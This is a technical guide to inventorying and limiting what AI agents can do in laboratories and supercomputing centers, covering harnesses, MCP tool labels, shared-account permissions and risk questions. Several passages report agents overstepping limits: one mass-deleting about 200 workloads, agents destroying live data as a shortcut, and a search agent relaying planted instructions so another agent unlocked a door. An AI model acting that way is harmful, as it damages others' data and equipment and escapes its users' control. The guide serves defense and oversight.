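# Listing and Limiting the Actions of AI Agents in Scientific Laboratories and Computing Facilities

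## What an AI agent can reach in a laboratory or computing facility

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it choose an action, carry it out, look at the result and choose again. An agent can edit a file on a research computer, start a simulation on a supercomputer, send data to an outside service or move a motor on a laboratory instrument. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, which governs the university's supercomputers, applies the term "agentic AI" to software that can run commands, create or delete files, submit or cancel jobs, install programs, use the network or direct other agents on a user's behalf.

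Several facilities connected agents to working equipment in 2025 and 2026. At Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, agents ran an X-ray microscope and a robot that makes polymer films (Vriza, Prince et al., *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, 2025). *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes two other systems. Heng Ma and colleagues connected agents to Argonne's Polaris supercomputer to simulate the motion of molecules, and Daniel Rosendo and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, used agents in experiments that span a supercomputing facility and a manufacturing one. In Toronto, an agent chose and submitted chemical measurements within limits that a researcher had approved (Liu, Isbrandt et al., *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026).

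### From the model's choice to its effect

A language model produces only text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and some laboratories write their own. At each turn, the harness sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of every available tool. A tool is a named function with parameters, such as "submit job" or "acquire image." To use a tool, the model returns a structured message with the tool's name and values for its parameters. The harness can then run the call, refuse it or ask a person to approve it. If it runs the call, it adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for the next step.

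A researcher might ask an agent to find out why last night's simulation failed and to run it again. According to USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, a guide from the University of Southern California's research computing center, the harness runs on the cluster under the researcher's account, while the model runs in its provider's cloud. The model first requests the job's log, which the harness reads and sends to the provider. The model finds that the job ran out of memory and requests a change to one line of the job script, and the harness writes the file. The model then requests the command that submits the script to the scheduler, the software that queues and places jobs on a shared computer. The operating system confirms that the account may run the command, and the scheduler queues the job. Hours later, perhaps after the agent's session has ended, the script runs on other machines. The harness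 processed only the short submission command and does not observe the thousands of file operations that may follow.

Tools can also run outside the harness, in separate programs called tool servers. Most newer servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server list its tools and any compatible harness call them. Connecting another server therefore lets an agent do more without changing the agent itself. MCP makes the harness side responsible for security policy and for obtaining the user's consent. Servers receive only the information they need and cannot read the whole conversation, so a server that moves a motor generally has no access to the agent's reason for moving it.

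One reason for using separate servers is to avoid software conflicts. Some instruments depend on old libraries or versions of Python that would clash with the agent's own software, according to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by staff at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

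On a shared computer, an agent commonly has no identity of its own and runs as a program belonging to whoever started it. Purdue RCAC's *Negishi Agent Context*, a guidance file for agents on a cluster at Purdue University's computing center, tells them that they have exactly their user's privileges. NSF NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reminds users that everything the assistant does counts against their own allocation, the computing time a center grants them, and that they remain fully responsible for its actions.

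Limiting an agent to its user's privileges still leaves it with broad access, because a researcher's privileges are broad. Li gives the example of an agent asked to diagnose a failed job in project A, whose user also belongs to project B. The agent can read project B's files and submit unrelated jobs. If it does, the operating system and the scheduler record ordinary activity by an authorized person, whether the agent did as the user asked, misunderstood the request or followed an instruction that somebody had planted in a log file. The task needs only part of the user's access, called its task scope, but the usual controls on a supercomputer are tied to the user's account and have no representation of the task.

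### Inside a shared computing facility

A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, or nodes, on a fast network. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides such systems into four zones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this general description as Special Publication 800-223. The right-hand column below applies the four zones to an agent on an ordinary user's account.

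| Zone | What it holds | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data-transfer nodes and web portals; the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks | Run commands, edit files, move data in and out, submit jobs |
| Compute | A few nodes to tens of thousands, often with graphics processors | Run any program that the user's jobs start |
| Storage | Fast parallel file systems for current work; slower campaign and archival storage for data that must last | Read, change or delete whatever the user can |
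| Management | The scheduler, system configuration, identity services and logs | Send requests to the scheduler; no direct login |

Users connect to a login node, which they share with many people. Purdue RCAC reserves its login nodes for editing, compiling, submitting jobs and light processing. Users submit heavy work to the scheduler, often Slurm, which assigns it to compute nodes.

The storage zone deserves the most attention from anyone about to start an agent. Its file systems can hold petabytes, too much to copy routinely, and Guo and colleagues warn that centers often don't back up user data by default, so deleting the wrong subdirectory can destroy its contents permanently. Some centers also delete old files automatically to keep the system fast, so a missing file doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Often little besides file permissions, enforced by the operating system, separates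 one user's files from another's. A later NIST publication, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), adapts 60 standard security controls to HPC systems.

### Instruments and self-driving laboratories

Large instruments have their own layers of control software. At a synchrotron, electrons circling in a ring give off intense X-rays, which feed dozens of experimental stations, or beamlines, at once. A scientist or an agent typically starts at the top layer, with a Python program. Many beamlines use Bluesky, a library that describes an experiment as a plan, such as a scan over an area. Its companion, Ophyd, represents each device as a Python object. Both sit on top of the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS), which represents every setting and reading on the machine as a named process variable. When a program writes a new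 number to the right process variable, a controller turns a motor, opens a shutter or starts a detector. The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, has more than 230,000 process variables, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025).

At the Argonne X-ray microscope, a one-sentence request to an AI agent can call for about 10,000 measurements. The instrument's basic scan command takes two motors, their start and end positions, the number of steps and the exposure time. In one test, Vriza and colleagues asked for a scan of 100 by 100 micrometers, at a resolution of one micrometer and 0.01 seconds per point, and left the agent to work out the start and end positions. Because of the radiation, nobody may enter the room around the instrument while the beam is on, so the scientists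 also work entirely through software. An agent with the same commands can do much the same things as they can.

At the Advanced Light Source, the agent worked on the accelerator itself. Given a single request, it looked up three days of records and wrote a script that moved sets of magnets through 30 positions and back while measuring the size of the beam. Hellert and colleagues estimate that preparing this by hand would have taken several hours, whereas the agent took a few minutes. An operator approved any command that changed the machine.

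What an agent can do depends on where it connects to the control system. An agent whose only tool acquires images can do nothing else, while one with general write access to process variables can change anything its connection allows, including in combinations that no one planned for. Interlocks at a lower level provide some protection by stopping equipment from entering an unsafe state, whatever command it receives. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform whose built-in agent ran a scan on a working beamline in May 2026. The device controllers and radiation-safety systems beneath the platform reject unsafe commands from both people and agents.

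A self-driving laboratory joins instruments like these into a loop that researchers call the design-make-test-analyze cycle, in which the analysis of one experiment is used to design the next. Robots have done much of the making and testing of samples for years. In *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, Sisson (2026) reports on a visit to the A-Lab in Berkeley for *Scientific American*. Robots there mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays through the night. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the line stops and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

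A person has usually been needed in every round to get from analysis back to design. Liu and colleagues gave this step to an agent in Toronto. The agent read the results and proposed the next measurement, while separate laboratory software checked each proposal and operated the instrument. An agent in that position determines what the equipment does next, even if it never controls a robot arm directly.

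### What a mistake costs

On a personal computer, a bad command from an agent usually harms one person, who may well have a backup. USC CARC warns that on a cluster the same mistake can delete the wrong directory or slow a login node for hundreds of users. Guo and colleagues note that listing a directory with millions of files can tie up a parallel file system, and an agent might do this while looking for a lost file. Where jobs share a compute node, a job that demands more memory than the node has can crash all the others. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) report in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* that MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing center now gives each node to one user at a time, partly for this reason.

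An agent can also do harm by wasting computing time. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing center in Berkeley, lists lost allocation time and unintended jobs among the results of incorrect commands. An agent that keeps resubmitting a failing job can use up computing time that a project needed for months of work.

Letting an agent read data is also a risk, because whatever it reads may be sent to the model's provider. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC*, a guide for users of a Finnish university's cluster, lists retention periods of up to five years for Anthropic's Claude and 30 days for OpenAI, and advises against letting an agent process any confidential data.

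An agent's mistakes can do even more harm when it controls instruments. At the Advanced Light Source, any interruption of the beam typically stops dozens of experiments on more than 40 beamlines for at least 30 minutes, and possibly several hours. Hellert and colleagues add that a single wrong magnet setting can damage hardware. A visiting group that loses its slot can wait months for another. Samples may be harder still to replace, since one burned by the beam can't be restored from a copy as a deleted file sometimes can. In the Toronto work, each reaction condition existed in a single well holding 0.2 milliliters, and many research samples, such as a biopsy or a crystal that took a year to grow, exist only once.

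### Least privilege and complete mediation

Computer scientists had worked out the basic principles for limiting this kind of damage by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* surveyed ways to keep the programs and users of a shared machine from harming one another. It includes eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course on computer security. Two of them apply directly to agents.

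Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even when nobody is attacking. An agent is a program, so the principle applies to it too. An agent repairing a job script should not be able to delete a project's data just because the researcher can. By this standard, an agent running on a full user account has too much access from the start.

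Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An agent running on its user's account defeats this requirement because the system cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the user's. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. A user who chooses "always allow" for an agent's command is similarly relying on an earlier approval.

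In practice, the two principles are hard to satisfy together. The harness has the user's request, so it has some basis for determining what the task needs, but it can check only commands. If it approves a command to run an analysis script, it has checked one action, and the script may then open or delete a thousand files. The operating system checks each of those operations, but only against the account's permissions.

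## How to list every action an agent could take

Judging whether an agent has too much access requires knowing what it can do. An action inventory is a written list of every action an agent could take, with each action's target, effect and limits. Making one takes seven steps, drawn from fields including computer security, research on agents' tools and aircraft safety engineering.

1. List every identity, key and account the agent holds.
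2. List the interfaces these open: tools, shells, schedulers, web services, instrument channels and screens.
3. Write each operation as a verb acting on a target, with the range of its parameters.
4. Label the kind of change it makes.
5. Record how far it reaches, whether anyone can undo it, how fast the agent can repeat it and who else it affects.
6. Add whatever the agent can start or hand on, such as jobs, scripts, scheduled tasks and sub-agents.
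7. Compare the list with logs, and repeat the work whenever a tool or permission changes.

In an invented example, a laboratory's agent operates a liquid chromatograph, an instrument that pumps a dissolved sample through a packed column so that its ingredients come out one after another. A researcher asks the agent to measure the product in 24 reaction samples. The agent orders the injections, then submits jobs to a Slurm cluster to analyze the results. The agent's harness runs on the laboratory's workstation, and its model runs at a commercial provider.

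### From accounts to operations

The inventory starts from the credentials this agent holds, rather than from the two things the researcher would probably say it does, injecting samples and submitting jobs. The agent has the service account that controls the chromatograph, the researcher's account on the cluster, the SSH key that opens that account and a key for the model provider. Any other key in a file that the agent can read also belongs on the list, even if nobody meant the agent to have it.

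The list should also record where the agent runs. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, permits users to run an agent on their own workstation, even if they keep SSH keys there. Giving those keys to an agent on somebody else's system, such as an online chatbot that can call tools, breaks LUMI's rule against sharing credentials. So does letting that chatbot run commands through a tool server the user has started on LUMI.

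One account can give an agent access to several interfaces, and different interfaces can lead to the same data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach the files through a dedicated tool, through a browser if it has the user's login, or through a program it writes if it has the right token. Someone who removes the dedicated tool and crosses "read Google Drive" off the list has overlooked the other two routes. A graphical interface is another route that is easy to overlook. If an agent can click around in the chromatograph's own control program, it can do whatever a person using that program can, even if the chromatograph's server offers few tools.

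The next step is to list the operations each interface allows. Manuals are a quick source. LUMI's introduction to Slurm, for instance, lists *sbatch* to submit a script, *srun* to start a parallel job, *squeue* to look at the queue and *scancel* to cancel jobs. Each operation then needs a target and a range. "Use the chromatograph" is too vague to check. "Inject 1 to 20 microliters from any of vials 1 to 96, with any saved method" is specific enough, and it shows that the agent can inject from other people's vials, since only 24 of the vials in the 96-vial tray belong to the researcher.

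The range listed for each input should be everything the interface accepts, which may be much wider than what anyone expects the agent to send. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses a notation that makes this range explicit. Every tool in EffectWorld, the paper's simulated office and online shop, has a "footprint," the resources it reads and writes. The footprint of the tool for updating a calendar event includes only the event whose identifier the tool receives. If the identifier isn't known in advance, a wildcard replaces it, and the footprint becomes every event. By the same reasoning, a tool that deletes the file at a path chosen by the model should be listed as "delete any file this account can delete."

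The length of the list depends on how the tools divide the work. Du and colleagues recommend giving an agent one tool that acquires an image, with the locations and scan steps as parameters, and hiding the separate commands for motors, shutters and detectors inside it. The inventory then needs one entry for that tool. If the agent uses the separate commands instead, each needs its own entry, and somebody also has to consider sequences of commands, such as opening a shutter and never closing it. Du and colleagues keep device-level access available for diagnosis and setup, so those commands still go on the list if the agent can reach them. At the extreme, a shell is a single entry that covers an open-ended set of actions.

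### What actions people give to agents

The largest count of agents' tools so far, by Stein at the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyze it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. About half of the published tools were for perception and 36% were for action, but action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months.

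General-purpose servers, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period, and 94% of those downloads involved tools for action. This growth makes an agent's possible actions harder to list, because a browser tool has far more possible uses than a tool that does one thing with one service.

The study is less informative about laboratories. Its categories include "physical extensions," such as robotic arms and laboratory tools, but tools for scientific research and technical analysis made up only 5% of the total and about 1% of downloads. Laboratories also write tools they never publish. The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers and count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. They are better evidence of what developers are trying out than of what agents do.

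### Labeling the effect

Most actions that agents take at research facilities fit into six effect classes: read, write, delete, execute, network and physical. An action can belong to more than one class. For example, installing a package uses the network, writes files and may execute code. Published schemes classify actions differently, and each covers something that the others don't.

EffectWorld has four labels for tools. A *pure* tool computes an answer from its inputs alone, and a *read* tool looks at stored information without changing it. A *write* tool makes a change that someone can correct later. A *destructive* tool makes a change that nobody can undo, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Kovalenko and Redchych classify tools by their consequences, so although sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, it counts as destructive because the recipients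 have read it.

A separate flag in EffectWorld records whether a tool is idempotent, meaning that calling it twice with the same inputs has the same effect as calling it once. Deleting a file is idempotent, unlike injecting a sample. The flag matters because agents do repeat actions. Kovalenko and Redchych cite an experiment in which leading agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

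*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that labels tools for mandatory access control, in which system-wide rules decide what each program may do. SEAgent labels each tool's target (local, external or physical), action (read, write or execute) and sensitivity (low, moderate or high). Two more labels record whether the data a tool returns is personal, and whether it comes from a trusted source or could contain anything, including planted instructions.

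These labels describe the tool and leave out the values the agent sends to it, because an attacker may have manipulated them. SEAgent's rules can check the values separately. This check is essential for instruments, because the same command may be harmless at one flow rate and ruin a column at another.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four optional yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to each tool. They cover whether the tool is read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat) or "open-world," meaning it deals with outside entities. MCP's developer documentation contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, and the destructive hint applies only to tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are cautious, so a program that follows the standard has to assume that an unlabeled tool can write, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

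Applying the three schemes to four laboratory actions brings out the differences.

| Action | EffectWorld | SEAgent | MCP hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a result file | Read | Local, read | Read-only |
| Delete a result file | Destructive, idempotent | Local, write | Destructive, idempotent |
| Inject a sample | Destructive, not idempotent | Physical, execute | Destructive, not idempotent |
| Submit an analysis job | Write or destructive, depending on the script | Local, execute | Destructive unless the server's author declares otherwise |

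EffectWorld and MCP have no label that marks an action as physical. SEAgent has one, but it puts creating and deleting a file under the same verb and separates them only by sensitivity grade. A laboratory can borrow from all three by recording what each action targets, whether it is reversible, and whether it is safe to repeat. None of the schemes helps much with computing jobs, because a job's effect depends on a script that the agent may not have written yet.

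### Checking a server's own labels

The MCP specification requires programs to treat the labels that tool servers supply as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so copying these labels is risky, even though it would save a great deal of work. The Model Context Protocol project explained in March 2026 that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files.

Many tools have no hints to copy. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found no hints on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Server authors tended to label all of their tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tools from servers in the official registry and found at least one hint on 74% of them. But 45% of those tools came from a single publisher that fills in all four hints on every tool.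 Without that publisher, the share with any hint was 52.8%.

The destructive hint appeared on 65.8% of the tools in that larger collection, but mostly on read-only tools, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were marked as destructive.

Tools' descriptions can also be wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their code, and flagged 1,907, or 11%, as inconsistent. In a test on 400 real tools, this method wrongly flagged about 4% of the consistent ones. If it erred as often across the whole collection, the true share would be nearer 8%. That is still high, because agents rely on these descriptions to choose their actions.

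About a quarter of the flagged tools had undeclared side effects. One, described as converting a "local" PDF file to text, uploaded the file to an outside service. Another, described as only saving code to a file, also changed the file's permissions. A laboratory that copied those descriptions into its inventory would have missed a network action and a change to security settings.

Somebody therefore has to read the code, or at least try the tool on data that doesn't matter. Searching for suspicious words isn't enough. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that looked for destructive tools by their verbs, hints and descriptions. It missed 83% of the destructive tools they found by listing every tool in 40 of the software repositories. Their definition works well for an inventory. They call a tool destructive if *some* call to it can irreversibly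 delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so each tool is labeled by the most harmful call it accepts, even if most calls are harmless.

A language model can write the first draft of the labels. Ji and colleagues had a model label their tools and then had people correct the labels. Yao and colleagues used two models, with a third to settle disagreements, and asked two people to label a sample of 60 tools independently. The people agreed with the models about whether a tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. The models labeled the other five destructive, while the people considered them reversible or harmless. These mistakes were on the cautious side, but the sample is small.

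Even a correct label doesn't restrict anything by itself. Yao and colleagues also traced how 41 popular open-source harnesses and toolkits handle an ordinary MCP call. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing under the default settings. Some of those 39 asked for approval with or without the label, and most never asked.

### Reach, reversibility and rate

Actions with the same label can differ enormously in how much harm they do. Deleting a project's only copy of its data does far more harm than deleting a scratch file, though both are deletions. The inventory should therefore record everything each action can affect, including what belongs to other people, and whether anyone can reverse the action.

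The inventory should record how each action can be undone and how the agent can check whether it happened. Suppose the agent orders an injection and the connection drops before it gets a reply. If it tries again, it may inject the sample twice. If it assumes the injection worked, the results may lack a measurement. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the agent can't resolve this uncertainty unless the tool provides a way to do so, such as a status query for that particular order or a guarantee that repeating the order has no further effect. MCP's idempotent hint covers repeated orders, but MCP's hints have no field for a status query or for the action that would undo a change, so the person making the inventory has to find these out and write them down.

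An agent can issue commands much faster than a person and can issue several at once. Du and colleagues warn that parallel calls can have unpredictable consequences on real instruments. They recommend marking a busy instrument as unavailable and limiting the rate of commands. The inventory should include whether such limits exist and who set them.

The list should include reads even though they change nothing, partly because whatever the agent reads usually goes to the model's provider. "Read project files" should therefore also be listed as a network action, unless the model runs on the facility's own machines. LUMI warns that error messages and secrets can reach the provider the same way.

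The other reason is that frequent queries put load on the scheduler. Agents waiting for a job tend to keep checking on it. An agent that runs *squeue* every two seconds during a six-hour job makes 10,800 queries, compared with 72 if it checks every five minutes. A May 2026 draft of LUMI's guide prohibits tools that query Slurm at intervals of seconds rather than minutes. According to the draft, such tools can slow the scheduler for everyone or make it stop responding, and accidents of this kind have already happened. LUMI has temporarily blocked users who overloaded Slurm or other services until they could prove that they had corrected their tools. The published guide has a more general warning that agents may "aggressively query Slurm."

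A read-only label would hide both problems. In one of the Model Context Protocol project's examples, a program skips the confirmation when a tool has the read-only hint.

### What the agent can start or hand on

Some actions lead to others that the agent never requests directly. A job's script runs with all the access of the researcher's account and can submit more jobs, so the entry for submitting a job has to include everything a program on that account could do. The same is true of a scheduled task, which repeats until somebody removes it.

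Writing a file can have similar consequences. If an agent edits a shared analysis script that a colleague runs every night, the agent's changes will run under the colleague's account. Installing software brings in other people's code. LUMI warns that agents may automatically install packages, some of them malicious, from public registries.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. In one of Ji and colleagues' experiments, a web-search agent had no tool for unlocking a door, but it could message an agent that controlled a smart lock. Following hidden instructions from its developer, the search agent asked the other agent to unlock the front door, and the other agent did so. The inventory of an agent that can message others therefore has to include what the recipients can do for it. Compiling it means tracing each listed action to any further actions it can trigger, until no new ones appear.

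### Actions that go wrong by timing or omission

So far the list contains only actions the agent might take. An agent can also cause damage by taking the right action at the wrong time or not taking it at all. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use for aircraft and autonomous vehicles, covers both cases.

STPA has four stages, according to Thomas (2020). The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, identify how each command in the diagram could be unsafe, and work out what could lead to that. Thomas (2013) describes four ways a command can be hazardous, which apply readily to the chromatograph.

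| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent finishes the samples and never washes the column, so salts from the solvent crystallize inside it |
| Giving it is unsafe | The agent injects from an empty vial and draws in air |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent injects before the column has settled after a change of solvent, which spoils the measurement |
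| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent leaves a pump running after the solvent bottle is empty |

A search through the available tools would not find the missing wash, because the agent never makes a call. Someone who knows the instrument has to catch it by asking what must happen and what follows if it doesn't.

STPA also covers what the agent learns after it acts. Thomas notes that accidents often happen when a controller has a wrong model of the process it controls. If the chromatograph's tool returns "accepted" when an injection joins the queue, an agent may assume the injection is finished and start analyzing an empty file. It therefore helps to record what each tool returns, and when.

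Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) analyzes an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines software that uses a language model for safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed before errors are resolved. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes identifying hazards with STPA, then preventing them by enforcing rules on where data may flow.

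These papers show that the method can be applied to agents, but not that it prevents accidents in laboratories. The method is also slow, because asking four questions about each of 13 actions makes 52 questions, many of which need an expert. A laboratory short of time could start with the physical actions and those that continue after the agent's session ends.

### An example inventory

The table lists what the chromatography agent could do. All its details, including the limits, are invented. The first five actions go through the instrument's tool server and the rest through a shell on the researcher's cluster account, which has access to two projects. The harness can't start sub-agents.

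| | Action and range | Effect class | Reach, and whether anyone can undo it | Rate, and who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read instrument status and results | Read, network | All stored runs; copies go to the model's provider | No limit; anyone whose results are stored |
| 2 | Inject 1–20 microliters from vials 1–96, with any saved method | Physical | Uses up sample permanently | One run every 15 minutes; everyone with a vial in the tray |
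| 3 | Edit a saved method: flow of 0.1–2 milliliters per minute, column at 20–60°C | Write, physical | Every later run that uses the method; settings can be restored, a damaged column can't | Any time; everyone who uses the method |
| 4 | Stop the current run | Physical | Loses the injected sample | Any time, including during a colleague's run |
| 5 | Wash the column and stop the pumps | Physical | Leaving it out can ruin the column | Once per batch; the next user |
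| 6 | Read files | Read, network | Both projects; copies go to the model's provider | No limit; everyone with data in either project |
| 7 | Create or overwrite files | Write | Both projects; older versions survive only under version control | No limit; colleagues who run shared scripts |
| 8 | Delete files | Delete | Both projects; no backup | Thousands in one command; both project teams |
| 9 | Submit jobs of up to 4 nodes and 24 hours | Execute | Anything the account can do; used computing time is gone | Up to 100 jobs at once; everyone who shares the allocation |
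| 10 | Query the job queue | Read | Changes nothing | No limit; all users, if it happens every few seconds |
| 11 | Cancel jobs | Execute | Any of the researcher's jobs; unsaved results are lost | All jobs in one command; colleagues waiting for results |
| 12 | Install packages from public registries | Network, write, execute | Outside code runs with the account's permissions; removing it doesn't reverse what it did | No limit; anyone who shares the software folder |
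| 13 | Schedule a repeating command | Execute | Anything the account can do, until someone removes the task | As often as every minute; depends on the command |

The researcher had two actions in mind, rows 2 and 9. Row 9 is by far the broadest of the instrument and job commands, although it looks routine. Several other actions have little to do with measuring 24 samples, and the agent can take them only because they come with the account or the tool server. Which of these the agent should keep is a separate decision.

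### Keeping the inventory current

Operators can check the list against logs of what the agent does. Du and colleagues recommend recording every tool call, with its arguments and return value, in a structured, searchable form. A logged action that isn't on the list means somebody missed an interface or a parameter. If a listed action never appears in months of logs, the agent may not need it.

The harness's log doesn't record what happens inside jobs. The scheduler's accounting records and the instrument's own log provide some of the missing information, but file operations inside a job may leave no record unless the center has arranged to collect one.

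The list goes out of date whenever the access behind it changes. A new version of a tool server can add tools or change what the old ones do, and Shi and colleagues name this drift as one way that descriptions become wrong. Yao and colleagues tied their findings to a fixed version of each server's code. Doing the same is sensible for an inventory, because an entry based on reading version 1.4 may not be true of version 1.5. The researcher's access can change too. Joining a third project would widen rows 6 to 9 even if nobody changed the agent.

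Agents can also make new tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the MCP servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, and notes that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own as they need them. The chromatography agent could already do this, because it has a shell and can write files. It could write a script and then use it as a tool, without any change to its accounts or permissions that would prompt someone to revise the list.

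## How to decide which actions to permit, restrict or block

Each action in an inventory needs to be permitted, restricted or blocked. An agent can take a permitted action freely. It can take a restricted action only within a set limit, on fewer targets or with a person's approval, and it cannot take a blocked action at all. Most cases can be decided by answering five questions.

1. Does the task need the action at all?
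2. What is the worst result within the parameters the agent may use?
3. Can anyone undo it, and how fast?
4. Would other people bear the harm?
5. How soon would someone notice?

### Applying the five questions

It is best to ask first whether the task requires the action. If it doesn't, the action can be blocked without affecting the task, and the other questions are unnecessary. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarize an email and so doesn't need tools that send or delete one. Needs change, however, and Malhotra, an Anthropic engineer, argues in the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026) against simply removing permission to delete, because the agent will eventually have a legitimate reason to delete something and a person will have to go back to pressing Enter for it.

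An action's worst possible result matters more than its likely one, because a small mistake can lead an agent to take the most extreme action its parameters allow. Malhotra describes a cleanup agent that set out to delete unused workloads, the programs running on a shared cluster. One stage of its command returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the command matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 in 90 seconds, disrupting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Agents also destroy things on purpose, as a shortcut. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on repairing computing infrastructure, reports three destructive file operations in the logs of 515 trials. In one, the agent deleted live data from the database it was repairing. The reviewers may not have checked every action, so three is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate.

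A mistake may be irreversible even when the software has an undo command. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's user can put it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring can do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change worked unless both edits touched the same line. Recovery time also matters, since copying a file back takes seconds, while recreating a lost simulation may take as long as running it did.

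A researcher can accept a risk to their own files, but not on behalf of colleagues. According to MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, when an agent keeps retrying a failed SSH login, a security program blocks the IP address it is using, which shuts out everyone who shares that address. The first block lasts two minutes and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before, so the tenth lasts about 17 hours. Recursive searches can also slow a shared file system for everyone, so NSF NCAR tells users to give each search a depth limit and an exact directory.

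Malhotra separates actions whose mistakes are easy to notice from those whose mistakes are not. If an agent wrongly switches a software test back on, the test visibly fails. If it wrongly switches one off, all the checks still pass while a bug gets through. Malhotra's team lets agents switch tests back on but not off. The same distinction applies to the chromatograph. An injection from an empty vial gives a visibly flat trace, whereas a slightly wrong flow rate changes the measured size of every peak and the results still look reasonable.

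Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* combines several of these questions into a shortcut. It advises giving agents freedom in "research," such as writing analysis code or drafting a job script, where mistakes usually do little harm and show up quickly. It advises reviewing every command in "operations," such as moving data, canceling jobs or changing permissions. The shortcut is a good default, but some research mistakes may never be noticed, such as an analysis script dropping a tenth of the measurements without an error message.

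### Estimating exposure

Agents repeat actions quickly, so it helps to put a number on how much harm could build up before anyone intervenes. This estimate is illustrative, not an established measure:

**exposure = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone can stop it**

The polling agent described earlier would make 43,200 queries a day at one every 2 seconds, or 288 at one every 5 minutes. NSF CAC's guidance for cluster users sets a minimum interval of 60 seconds for repeated monitoring, which allows 1,440 a day. The harm per query is tiny and hard to measure, but the two rates can be compared without measuring it. Polling every 5 minutes instead of every 2 seconds cuts the exposure by a factor of 150, and the agent finds out at most five minutes late that its job has finished.

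Harm from computing jobs is naturally measured in node-hours. A node-hour is one node in use for one hour. An agent can submit eight jobs in seconds, and if each job requests 4 nodes for 12 hours, together they commit 8 × 4 × 12 = 384 node-hours. If the jobs start at once and someone cancels them after an hour, they will have used 32 node-hours. The example inventory allows up to 100 jobs of 4 nodes for 24 hours each, or 9,600 node-hours.

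Suppose a recursive deletion command removes 500 files a second and each file took 0.1 node-hours to produce. If the researcher stops it after two minutes, 60,000 files are gone, and recreating them takes 6,000 node-hours. With a limit of 100 deletions an hour, the agent could delete at most 100 files in those two minutes, and recreating them would take 10 node-hours. If no one stopped it for eight hours overnight, the limited agent could delete 800 files. The formula gives 14.4 million for an unlimited agent, but most projects contain fewer files than that, so it could delete at most the files that exist.

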